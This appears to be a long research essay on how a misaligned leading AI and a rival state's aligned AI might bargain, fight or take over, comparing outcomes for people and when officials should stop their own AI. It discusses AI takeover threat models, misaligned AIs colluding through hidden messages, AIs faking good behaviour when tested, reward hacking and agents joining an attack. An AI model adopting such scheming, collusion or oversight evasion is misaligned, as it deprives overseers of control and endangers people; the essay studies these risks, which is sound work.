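**Inspection** works best on things that people can see and count. Inspectors can check whether a data centre is switched off, and in the scenario they later fit tamper-resistant devices that confirm a server isn't training an AI. The devices work only because people paid for the research beforehand. An AI's intentions are much harder to inspect. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car will pay less for every car. A weaker AI that can't tell whether the stronger one is deceiving it will want better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than the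 stronger one will give.

With **mutual dependence**, each side would lose too much by breaking the deal, as when Agent-4 and Deep-2 merge their workforces. The leader and rival could depend on each other if, say, the leader's data centres needed replacement chips that only the rival state could make. But the leader would have a strong reason to learn to make the chips itself, and once it could, the rival would need another source of protection.

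A **jointly built enforcer**, such as Consensus-1, avoids this problem if it ends up stronger than both AIs. The AI Futures Project compares it to a government that people accept so that their neighbours can't rob them. The AIs in the scenario trust it because they designed it, while many world leaders trust it by mistake. A much weaker AI would be in nearly the same position as those leaders, because it could read the whole design and still miss the part that favoured the leading AI.

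The two AIs could also build a successor with **merged goals**, weighted by each AI's strength. Gatlen doubts that this is practical, because an AI's values are hard to separate from the rest of its network. He gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. This estimate is again an intuition, but if it is right, the transplant could come too late, because the race could end in months.

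A deal is harder to make when one of the AIs is aligned to its state. A misaligned AI can trade away part of what it wants, but the state's AI mainly aims to do what its government says. A successor that combined both AIs' goals would have to disobey the government whenever an order broke the deal. The weaker AI's makers would then no longer have an AI aligned to their state, and they might prefer to fight while they still had one.

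Gatlen thinks the weaker AI might persuade its government to threaten the stronger AI's laboratories or bomb its data centres, or convince the world to shut both AIs down. He gives about a 70% chance that the Chinese AI could do enough damage to get a deal from Agent-5 if negotiating took no time and carried no risk. His main objections are that the deal would be hard to negotiate and enforce, since both AIs would need time to check each other's work while overseers grew suspicious and other developers built better models.

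All these methods work better if both sides adopt them while the lead is small. Once the lead grows, the leader has less reason to accept an inspector or enforcer that could later stop it.

### Limits on a war

Even if talks fail, the two AIs might keep the war limited. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side does better by choosing limited war if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same.

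States have often used obvious boundaries to define restraint, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional bombs. Such a boundary works better if both sides have something similar to lose. Goldstein thinks AIs and people would have trouble finding one, because an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory that people could agree to spare in return for the AI sparing theirs.

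A contest between two AIs is more balanced in this respect, because both have data centres and could agree not to attack them. But the rival also has to protect its state's cities, and a threat to the leading state's cities may not deter a misaligned AI. Goldstein adapts an old proposal for published "price lists" by matching each human city with a computing cluster. The rival state could use such a list to announce which of the leading AI's data centres it would destroy for each city it lost. This gives the leading AI a reason to spare the cities, if the rival can find and hit the data centres.

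Goldstein's other suggestions include better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast AIs improve, trade with AIs, and giving them political rights or their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Limits on improvement most directly address a growing lead, but two states in a race have the least reason to adopt them. Goldstein also leaves AIs far more powerful than people out of his analysis. He compares a conflict with them to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses so little by fighting that models of bargaining no longer apply.

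### Trade or theft

An AI that far ahead might still leave people alive because they were useful to it. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a misaligned superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips and places no value on human welfare. People own the zinc, and the AI can either buy it or steal it. The paper then weakens people's position step by step.

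| People's position | What the AI does | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | It buys the zinc | Punishing the AI costs people less than letting it steal |
| They can't punish it, but can move to another AI's territory | It takes only some of the zinc | The AI is patient |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | It taxes them and leaves enough for them to keep working | The AI is patient |
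| The AI has only one chance to take from them | It pays in advance for zinc they haven't made yet | The AI is patient enough to wait for delivery |

Suppose the AI could steal 100 tonnes of zinc this year, but people would then have so little reason to work that it could get only 10 tonnes a year afterwards. If it taxed them instead, it would get 40 tonnes every year. Taxing gives up 60 tonnes now and gains 30 tonnes in each later year. In Thompson's model, the AI is patient enough to prefer taxing if it values next year's zinc at least two thirds as much as this year's.

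People do worse at each step, but Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and the AI also cares little about the future. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can live indefinitely. The result could still be terrible, because in his model slavery is one way for an AI to have a long-term interest in human output. That interest protects slaves only from cruelty that makes them less productive.

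The crucial assumption is that the AI gets less after it steals. Suppose it could replace the workers with robots and make 50 tonnes a year on the same land. Stealing would then give it 100 tonnes now and 50 a year afterwards, which is better than a 40-tonne tax every year, so it would steal however patient it was. Thompson replies that a superintelligence might leave zinc to people because it had better uses for its own computing power. That may be true while computing power is scarce, but people also need food, land and energy, and it could become cheaper to run a robot than to keep a worker alive.

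He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could offer it something in exchange for doing less harm, and that they would try harder to find such a deal if the harm were greater. But an AI that needs nothing from people may not want anything they can offer.

In Thompson's model, the aligned rival would help people because it gives them another place to go and might be able to punish theft. But it could also make the leader less patient. A leader that expects its rival to overtake it in six months has little reason to protect zinc production ten years from now. People would be better off with a rival strong enough to shelter them but not about to overtake the leader, though that would be hard to arrange.

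### Would misaligned AIs unite against people?

The leader could also look for allies among other misaligned AIs. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such AIs would cooperate even if they hated each other. Its main reason is that they can communicate with each other much faster than with people. In its example, a tribe tries to play two colonial empires against each other. The tribe makes one empire a reasonable offer, but between its meetings with that empire, the two empires meet many times, discover the scheme and agree on something better for themselves.

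The post also gives more exotic reasons the AIs might cooperate. As AIs become better at reasoning, they may reason more alike, so each could predict that the other would cooperate if it did, and they might reach an agreement without communicating. They might also inspect each other's code, or exchange messages hidden in ordinary text where people couldn't detect them. The post describes these arguments as plausible but unnecessary, since human elites have often joined forces to exploit weaker people without these abilities.

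There are also strong reasons to expect the AIs to betray each other. If one AI wants every galaxy for paperclips and another wants every galaxy for staples, they can't both get everything they want, and each new AI is another competitor. If two AIs can share the world equally by waiting, but either could win most of it with a surprise attack, each is tempted to strike first. An AI could also gain people's trust by exposing its partner's plot. An AI that is improving more slowly than its partner has an extra reason to expose the plot, because it will lose to its partner if it waits.

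These arguments depend on different assumptions. An alliance is more likely if the AIs can divide what they win and check that each keeps to the deal. Betrayal is more likely if surprise attacks work well and nobody can enforce a deal. Neither argument applies to every group of misaligned AIs, since only some would be able to trust each other.

A rival loyal to its state changes the first argument more than the second. *A Common-Sense Case* says any of the AIs could include people in the negotiations, but none would have a reason to. This rival would have a reason to include at least the people its government cares about. It could report everything the leading AI told it and refuse any deal that killed its state's citizens. But it might agree to a deal that sacrificed everyone else, particularly if its government approved.

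The speed of negotiation would still cause trouble for the rival's government. The two AIs could exchange thousands of proposals while a president slept, leaving him to accept or reject a treaty he couldn't fully understand. A loyal AI would explain it honestly, but he would have to rely on its judgement of a much more capable opponent.

A commenter on the post expects partly aligned AIs to form a coalition because they all care somewhat about people. Misaligned AIs might then form a coalition against them, much as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War, and would probably turn on each other if they won. The rival would be a natural member of the first coalition if its government wanted allies. If its government wanted to rule the other members, they would have reason to fear both coalitions, and some might make their own deals with the leading AI.

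## Which victory would be worse for people

If the two AIs can't make a deal, or one of them breaks a deal they made, a single winner may end up with everything. To compare the possible winners, we have to decide what to count, and we could count at least four things.

Survival measures how many of the roughly eight billion people now alive would live through the victory. Freedom and welfare measure how well they and their children would live afterwards. The worth of the long-term future covers everything later. A civilisation that settled other star systems might have trillions of members for millions of years, so a mediocre future would be an enormous loss by this yardstick. The last yardstick is the risk of suffering on a vast scale, for example if the winner created digital minds (conscious beings that exist on computers) and tortured them.

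These yardsticks can rank the two victories differently. Suppose the misaligned AI would kill everyone quickly and fill the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing, while the rival state would keep 99% of people comfortable and the other 1%, about 80 million, in agony forever. The state's victory is better for survival and for most people's welfare. But someone who mainly wants to prevent vast suffering would prefer the misaligned AI's victory, because nothing left in the galaxy could suffer.

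The ranking can also change when neither victor is cruel. If the misaligned AI wanted only space and left people to govern the Earth, they might be freer than under a rival state that imposed a dull but humane dictatorship. The long-term future might still be better under the dictatorship, because people would live in other galaxies.

### A victory for Beijing

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (October 2025), Oscar Delaney counts welfare and gives no separate weight to democracy or human rights. On that basis, he finds some common objections to the CCP less decisive than they seem. The persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans is tragic, but it would be a tiny part of a future with trillions of people. Repression might also ease, because a government that nobody can overthrow has less to fear from protest. If small drones could stop any violent rebel, the police would have less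 reason to monitor what everyone else said. And a superintelligent planner should avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine.

Delaney holds these views tentatively. He notes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely loosened their control, and that freedom of speech may not be worth much if what people say can't change anything.

His main worry is that such a future might miss moral ideas that hardly anyone holds yet but that the best futures may depend on. Concern for animals, for example, would once have seemed odd. He thinks a liberal society is more likely to discover such ideas and take them seriously than one under the CCP, where a few leaders would keep most of the power. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but does far better in this respect, so he blames the system of government rather than Chinese values. Readers who care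 mostly about people now alive might give this loss little weight.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, replied that the West also has more of the ideas Delaney would most dislike, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. He doubted that Western government would survive AGI, and thought groups with strange beliefs might set up space colonies with huge computing power and their own laws. Dai was torn but thought he might slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future, despite his family's history with the Party. He considered both futures very risky.

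### How many people want a hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes David Althaus and Clare Harris's survey data on eternal punishment, which covered 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One question was whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers looked for people who agreed, who also chose "forever" as how long the most evil people should suffer, and who separately said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

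In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. China's population is mostly atheist or agnostic, so this goes against Dai's suggestion that such beliefs are more common in the West.

There are reasons to doubt the difference, though. Only 1,084 respondents remained after the researchers removed those who had failed two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, given impossible birth years or badly contradicted themselves. A reader found a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents apparently thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. That table included nearly all respondents, and in the filtered sample the figure was 10%. The reader said that if so many Chinese respondents had been careless, those who remained might be less reliable too.

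Random clicking wouldn't explain the results. Someone who clicked at random would meet all three conditions only about 4% of the time, because "forever" was one of 11 options and only three of the seven points on the agreement scale counted as agreeing. But someone who always clicked the last option would meet them every time. The national samples were also small. If the filtered respondents were split evenly among the six countries, each had about 180, and a result of 19% would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points.

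Many people who choose such an answer would also never act on it, and governments don't base policy on surveys of their citizens' views about hell. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what either state would do after winning. It does suggest that a wish for endless punishment isn't confined to one country or to religious people.

The record of governments is probably more informative. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatics, defined as people who are certain they are right, hate an enemy group and accept any means. It attributes less than 3% to democracies. Among current governments, it classes only those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly fanatical. China's government is authoritarian, but has replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatism. A reader of the paper objected that Western powers encouraged the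 killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66. Blaming only the killers' own government for such deaths makes democracies look better.

### Whether a victorious regime would last

A cruel government that falls after 20 years does far less harm than one that never falls. The most totalitarian regimes of the past century didn't fall to protest. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and North Korea's government has survived since 1948. A state that won the contest would have no foreign army to fear. Its AI could watch everyone and advise the police, and if the AI also found a way to stop ageing, the leader might not die of old age.

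*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also gives reasons for optimism. Fanatical regimes reject evidence, quarrel with possible allies and drive away talented people. But these weaknesses matter mostly because the regime has competitors, so they would matter much less if it had beaten everyone.

A better argument against permanent lock-in is that rulers change their minds or their successors disagree with them. The CCP abandoned much of Mao's programme after he died. An AI that follows instructions would carry out a reformer's orders as readily as it carried out his predecessor's. If the state had given its AI a fixed doctrine, a reformer would first have to defeat the AI.

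Some people hope to avoid this problem by asking an AI to do what its ruler would want after learning more and reflecting. This might help if the ruler is merely mistaken. But a fanatic might regard changing his beliefs as a sin, so the person he wishes he were could be even more fanatical.

On this evidence, a victorious dictatorship could last a very long time, but people would have some chance of getting rid of it. They would have no chance of recovering from extinction, and probably very little chance of removing a hostile superintelligence.

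### An American victory

Supporters of an American victory mostly point to the country's institutions. Commenters answering Tomás B. mentioned courts, a free press and regular elections. One suggested that voters might get a few chances to change course in the early years of AGI, before anything became permanent. Another argued that the world would hear less about early warnings from a Chinese project, citing Beijing's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Foreigners can't vote in either country, but people of many nationalities have relatives in the United States who can.

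Other commenters were less impressed. One said that US productivity gains over the past 50 years had gone mainly to the very rich, and expected the CCP to share the wealth from AGI more fairly. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give people money even in recessions. A third argued that neither system of government was designed to contain something with godlike power. On that view, their differences might matter less than the culture and character of whoever shaped the AI.

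The institutional argument seems the strongest of these, but it depends on the institutions surviving the victory. If the AI answers to the president personally, he may be able to cancel the next election. If it refuses to help with a coup, as an AI that answered to the law would, Americans would still have a way to remove bad leaders, and Chinese citizens don't have one.

### Losing power under an obedient AI

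*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI plotted against them. Governments look after their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, work and serve in the army. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AIs did the work, governments could tax their profits instead, and machines could replace the police. Politicians could then ignore citizens with few consequences, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their people.

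In the milder version, people might be rich and still vote, but AIs would write laws too complicated for them to understand, and politicians would sign what their AIs recommended. In the worse version, companies run by AIs would outbid people for land and energy. A field that fed a village might be worth ten times as much if a data centre were built on it, so food could become unaffordable while the economy grew. All of this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

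Much of the pressure to replace human officials and soldiers with AI comes from competition, since a country that insists on keeping them may fall behind one that doesn't. If the rival state won outright, it would no longer face this pressure and could put people back in charge. But it would probably have automated much of its army and civil service to win, and its rulers would have to give up power voluntarily.

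Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. If the state wins, people could therefore survive and live well but have little freedom. Some people, the rulers, would still be able to reverse that outcome.

### What a misaligned AI would do with people

Many AI safety researchers expect a victorious misaligned AI to kill everyone, mostly without malice. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two reasons. Human bodies contain material an AI could use, and people who have built one superintelligence could build a second. The AI might prevent the second by watching everyone, but killing them would probably be easier.

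A common reply is that people haven't killed all the cows. The post answers that people don't yet know how to take a cow apart and turn it into something more useful, and that the number of horses fell dramatically once cars arrived.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that people could die as a side effect of industrial growth. An expanding AI economy might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. The AI would spare people only if it cared about them enough to use resources to keep them alive. It might also have picked up preferences about people during training and, to satisfy those preferences, alter people so much without their consent that they were effectively dead.

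People who expect the AI to spare us argue that it might give up very little by doing so. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest could easily leave us our share, and even slight concern for people might be enough to make it do so. But the AI would have to give up more at first, while its mines and factories were still on Earth. And even if it cared slightly about people, it might care slightly more about some other use for the planet.

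Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill differ widely. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought a takeover was closer to 50% than 99% likely to kill billions. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back instead of waiting for factories to kill them. They would be especially likely to fight in this case, since the rival state has an army and an AI to help direct it. The winner would also have more reason to see people as dangerous, having just fought them.

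#### Whether the AI's future could be worth anything

Even if all humans died, the AI's future might still have moral worth. If neither the AI nor anything it made had experiences, that future would have no moral worth to someone who thinks only experience matters. But if AIs can be happy, a civilisation of happy AIs could contain far more happiness than humanity ever has.

How bad the AI's victory would be also depends on its goals. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, lists drives an AI might learn from completing tasks, such as making progress minute by minute, keeping code well organised and wanting to solve important problems. An AI that wanted only tidy code could fill the universe with well-run projects that benefited nobody. An AI that wanted to solve important problems might do science for a billion years, which many people would see as having some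 value.

An AI without malice could also create vast suffering. If its most efficient workers were digital minds that felt pain, it might run trillions of them. Nobody knows how likely this is, so we can't assume that an AI's victory is the safe choice if we want to avoid suffering. Even if the AIs were happy, that wouldn't help the people they had killed.

### Davidson's case against human takeover

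Davidson compares an AI taking over the world with a person or small group using AI to do so. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls his work a rough research note. LessWrong readers discussed it at length under the title *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One came to believe, with a lot of uncertainty, that the arguments instead favoured human takeover as the less bad outcome.

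#### Are AIs nicer on average?

Davidson's first premise is that AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than people do. Our ancestors gained an evolutionary advantage from being selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from it. Developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour, and they can monitor an AI's actions, and even its reasoning, much more closely than a parent can a child's.

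When he wrote this in January 2025, he described current models as humble, cooperative and kind. Evidence from 2026 suggests that models behave best in the situations where their makers have trained them to behave well. In Hall's tests, even the models that refused open requests for help with repression almost always complied when the work looked like routine programming. Most of the OpenAI agents that had spent hours on the shared message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

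Davidson had anticipated some of this, expecting future models to spend much more of their training on tasks that a program marks automatically, which would make them productive but not necessarily kind. The commenter evhub thought such training would make alignment much harder, so that Davidson's view would no longer hold. Another commenter replied that developers could still control an AI's values through its training data. OpenAI's experience supports evhub, because its training unintentionally rewarded cheating.

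Others objected that good behaviour in training proves little, because a clever AI might fake it to avoid being changed. Someone asked for evidence that Claude would become less nice if it believed it had taken over the world, and nobody produced any. But testing for this wouldn't settle the question for a future AI that could tell it was being tested.

#### What seizing power tells us

The comparison is between an AI that seizes power and the kind of person who would try to take over the world. Most people would never try, and those who would are probably more ruthless and self-obsessed than average. An AI that seizes power isn't typical either, because its training has failed at least in part.

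Davidson thinks that an AI's seizing power should lower our opinion of it only moderately, because training an AI to accept human control is different from training it to have good values. Suppose 80% of AIs would accept human control and 90% of those have good values, while only half of the 20% that would seize power have good values. Learning that an AI has seized power then lowers the chance that it has good values from 82% to 50%. If 80% of all people have good values but only 20% of those who would seize power do, an AI that seizes power is still more likely to have good values than a person who does.

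The result depends on the 50% figure. Several people in the LessWrong thread thought that any AI capable of taking over would probably have more or less random goals. If only 2% of the AIs that would seize power had good values, the person would be a bad bet but still better than the AI.

Another commenter suggested comparing worlds in which developers only just failed to align their AI with worlds in which they only just succeeded. An AI that was nearly aligned would be more likely to keep some human values. This may apply here, because the rival's developers succeeded, so alignment was possible at their AI's level of capability. The leader's developers might therefore have failed by a small margin. But if they failed because their AI was more capable, the rival's alignment is much weaker evidence that they came close.

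#### How much values can vary

People's values differ, but we know roughly what most people like, such as friendship, games and love. We know much less about what a future AI might want. Even if AIs are better on average, the wider range of things they might want could make the ones that seize power worse than the people who do.

Davidson doubts that AIs would want anything truly alien, because he thinks the world falls naturally into concepts that people and AIs both use. But an AI can learn the wrong concept. Researchers trained a system to recognise tumours, and it learned to recognise the rulers in the photographs instead. A commenter expected such mistakes to become harder to describe in human terms as AIs become more complex, but admitted to having no strong evidence.

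The disagreement matters most for whether humanity survives. One commenter argued that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. Another replied that rulers have always needed other people, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced everyone with AIs he preferred. The first commenter answered that rulers usually want something from other people, even if it is only their fear, and that any survivors might eventually build a better world. An AI companion could weaken a ruler's desire for other people, because it might be more entertaining than any courtier. The chance that survivors build a better world would remain as long as the ruler left enough people alive.

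Readers also disagreed about what a dictator would do with space. One expected him to make life miserable nearby but take little interest in distant galaxies, which might then turn out well. Another thought he would use every galaxy he could reach as fuel to keep himself alive. The first view seems more plausible for a ruler who wants admiration, and the second for one who is terrified of death.

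#### Sadism and revenge

People sometimes hurt others because they enjoy it or want revenge. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have either motive, because neither follows from having alien values and developers will try not to train either into it. This seems to be his most convincing premise, since an AI that wants zinc, for example, has no reason to hurt people once it has the zinc.

Even so, the worst people to give an AI to may be fanatics rather than simple conquerors. A reply to a reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that conquerors have no reason to inflict eternal suffering and might be open to compromise, whereas fanatics might see the suffering as justice.

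An indifferent AI could still be cruel during the contest. If its rival cared about a city, the leading AI might torture the people there to force a concession. Torture would stop being useful once the leading AI won, so it is a greater risk during the war than after it.

#### Competence

Davidson gives a lot of weight to his last premise, that an AI able to seize power would be very intelligent and would avoid mistakes a person might make. For example, a careless human ruler might issue a threat that forced him into a disastrous war, or allow a technology that let any small group destroy civilisation.

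He also says that someone who followed an AI's advice could do just as well. That removes most of the difference here, because the rival state has an obedient AI. The state might still lose this advantage if its leader ignored advice he disliked. Competence also doesn't help people if the competent AI's goal requires their deaths.

### How a state differs from a lone usurper

Davidson's argument applies less strongly to a state than to a person who seizes the world, because the rival state's leaders already held power before the race began. A dictator who killed his competitors on the way up has shown that he is unusually ruthless, but a prime minister who won an election and then defended her country against a hostile AI has not. If either went on to conquer neutral countries after beating the misaligned AI, that would be further evidence against them.

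A state also contains many people who want different things. Its officials might argue with a terrible order, and its next leader might cancel it. But an obedient AI could let one person dismiss everyone else, and the state's victory would then soon become a lone usurper's. A state can also be worse than a usurper, because a party or church can teach its hatreds to each new generation, while one man's grudges may die with him.

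How the state got its AI matters too. One commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that if laboratories protect their weights badly, people willing and able to steal superintelligence will end up controlling it, and expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. That argument doesn't apply to a rival state that built its own AI carefully, though there may be other reasons to distrust that state.

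### Which victory is worse in each case

Neither the task cheat nor the overreacher aims to rule the world. If one of them won, its government would probably end up in charge, so we would mostly be comparing two governments. If one of the other misaligned AIs won, it would decide for itself what happened to people.

The table gives most weight to survival and vast suffering because mistakes about either would be hardest to reverse. It separates a schemer with slight concern for people from one with none, since even slight concern could decide whether people live. Each entry names the victory that is probably worse and the premise that judgement depends on. The judgements about the decent refuser assume that its good values would survive absolute power, which nobody has been able to test.

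| Government of the rival state | Decent refuser | Schemer that cares slightly about people | Indifferent schemer | Malicious AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy that can still vote its leaders out | The AI's, narrowly: people couldn't remove it if it made a mistake | The AI's: people would live but lose most of the future | The AI's: it has little reason to spare people | The AI's: it wants people to suffer |
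| Pragmatic one-party state | The state's: the AI has better values than the rulers | Unclear: people might be freer under the AI but lose most of space | The AI's: the rulers want living citizens | The AI's: it wants people to suffer |
| Ruthless dictator with no ideology | The state's: the way he gained power selected for ruthlessness | The state's, narrowly: the AI has less interest in controlling people | The AI's: the dictator wants other people around him | The AI's: he is cruel when it suits him, but the AI is cruel for its own sake |
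| Fanatical regime | The state's: the rulers want revenge on their enemies | The state's: the AI has no wish to punish anyone | The AI's for survival, the state's for suffering: this depends on whether the rulers would really build a hell | The AI's, narrowly: the regime would at least spare its believers |

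## Whether the leading state should stop its own AI

Officials in the leading state would have to decide whether to stop their AI before they knew whether it was misaligned, or in what way. They might have a whistleblower's memo, a few strange test results and a warning from the rival state that they didn't trust. Stopping a loyal AI could let the rival dominate the world without averting any danger, while continuing to use a scheming one could let an AI that nobody controls take over.

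### How sure the officials would need to be

A small model shows how strong their suspicion would have to be. Let *H* be the value of the future if their AI turns out to be aligned and wins, *M* the value if it is misaligned and wins, and *S* the value if the rival state's aligned AI wins. Let *q* be the probability that their own AI is misaligned. If they keep using it and it is certain to win, they can expect

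(1 − *q*) × *H* + *q* × *M*.

If stopping it is certain to hand victory to the rival, they get *S*. Stopping is therefore better when

*q* > (*H* − *S*) ÷ (*H* − *M*).

With *H* at 1 and *M* at 0, an official who values the rival state's victory at 0.4 should stop the AI if it is more than 60% likely to be misaligned. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the value of a future this way. But they show that the decision depends mostly on how likely the AI is to be misaligned and how good or bad the rival's victory would be.

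| Change to the example | Stop if the chance of misalignment is above |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| The official thinks better of the rival state (*S* = 0.8) | 20% |
| The rival's AI has only a 50% chance of being aligned, and its victory is worth nothing if it isn't | 80% |
| A misaligned leader would leave people something (*M* = 0.3) | 86% |
| A misaligned leader's victory would be at least as good as the rival state's (*M* = 0.4 or more) | Stopping never pays |
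| One attempt in four to shut down a misaligned AI fails, and the AI then wins | 67% |

Officials could misread the third row if they treat the two AIs as unrelated. If both countries used similar methods, evidence that one AI is misaligned is also evidence that the other is, so the officials' reason to stop their own AI would grow more slowly than their suspicion of it.

The size of the lead doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the leader would win only 70% of the time. The rival wins the other 30% of the time, just as it would if the officials stopped, so the threshold stays at 60%. But if carrying on meant a war that destroyed 0.1 of the value whoever won, the threshold would fall to about 46%.

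The threshold also depends on how much a person values each state's victory. A person in a third country might value an American victory at 0.8 and a Chinese one at 0.7. If an American AI were in the lead, this person would want it stopped once the chance of misalignment passed 12.5% (0.1 ÷ 0.8). An American official who values the same two victories at 1 and 0.4 would accept nearly five times that risk, and foreigners would bear much of it.

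### If stopping only costs time

A state with a real lead could stop its AI, build a safer one and perhaps still win. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, stopping would be worth 0.7 (half of 1 plus half of 0.4), and the threshold would fall from 60% to 30%. If the replacement had a 20% chance of being misaligned too, the threshold would be 40%.

Scher and colleagues think that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives America a longer lead, of one to two years, and that the safety rules under discussion would add only 1–2% to the cost of training. But those rules mostly require companies to test their models and publish their safety policies. A government that had caught its best AI scheming would have to do much more, and that could easily take the whole six months.

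If the leading state pauses its AI development, its lead may shrink by less than the length of the pause. Chinese developers make part of their progress by copying American models, so they would slow down too if there were no new ones to copy. Kokotajlo therefore suggests that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. The argument is weaker if the rival state already has an AI that can do research by itself.

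Even a short stop could be valuable if the officials used it to test the AI. For example, suppose 100 governments were in this position, half of them with a misaligned AI. Carrying on is worth 1 with an aligned AI and 0 with a misaligned one, while stopping is worth 0.4 either way. If all the governments carried on, the total would be 50, and if they all stopped, it would be 40. A test that caught 80% of misaligned AIs and wrongly flagged 10% of aligned ones would flag 45 AIs. If only those 45 governments stopped, they would get 18 between them. The other 55 would carry on, 45 of them with an aligned AI, which would bring the total to 63.

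That gain would justify giving up several weeks of a seven-month lead. The gain disappears if misaligned AIs recognise the test and behave well, because the test would then flag them no more often than aligned ones. Officials who expected this would do better to use evidence the AI couldn't prepare for, such as the contradictions between isolated copies in *AI 2027*.

### What the race models assume

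In most formal models of an AI race, each side can gain speed by giving up safety. The side that is behind has more reason to do this, so the weaker AI tends to be more dangerous. In this case, the stronger AI is the more dangerous one.

Much of the later work builds on the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can skimp on precautions to finish sooner. More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More information can also increase the danger. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind has an obvious reason to drop a safety test. Such a race could include a weaker but safer team only if that team resisted this temptation.

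*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people behaved similarly. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought higher immediate rewards, but players who chose it accumulated a risk to themselves, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Their choices reflected their opponents' actions, their fear of falling behind and their appetite for risk. In a real race, the danger would fall on everyone, so each competitor would have even less reason to be careful.

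#### Would each side prefer that both stopped?

Supporters of racing often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. By that measure, a state that pauses while its opponent continues always becomes less secure.

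The measure assumes that a state controls the capability it builds. Suppose the leading AI has a capability of 10 and the rival 6, and the multiple is 1. The leading state's security appears to be 4. But if its AI is working against it, the 10 also counts against the state, and its security is −16. Switching the AI off would improve this to −6.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race to AGI is not a prisoner's dilemma, because racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) calls it a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both held back and races only because it expects the other to.

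They reach this conclusion from the same assumptions that supporters of racing make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. An AI that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded it might no longer need to answer to voters. A rival might also attack the project before it produced such an AI, unless the rival didn't understand the danger, couldn't detect the project or thought it could still win the race.

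A rival state whose aligned AI is close behind might well think it could win. It would have good reason to fear the leading AI but much less to fear its own, so it would want only the leading state to stop. Katzke and Futerman's case for mutual restraint is therefore weaker here than in a race where both sides doubt their AIs.

#### A leader that pauses and a laggard that doesn't

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which hasn't yet been peer reviewed, comes closer to this case. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth less, or nothing if the winner takes everything. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states equally. Racing while the other state pauses improves a state's chance of winning.

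Suppose the winner takes everything, and the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, its chance falls to about 67%, according to Roussel and colleagues' formulas at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot. The frontrunner would accept the lower chance if the catastrophe was at least about as bad as victory was good. The laggard would keep racing unless the catastrophe was nearly four times as bad as that. Between those two values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "Subversion".

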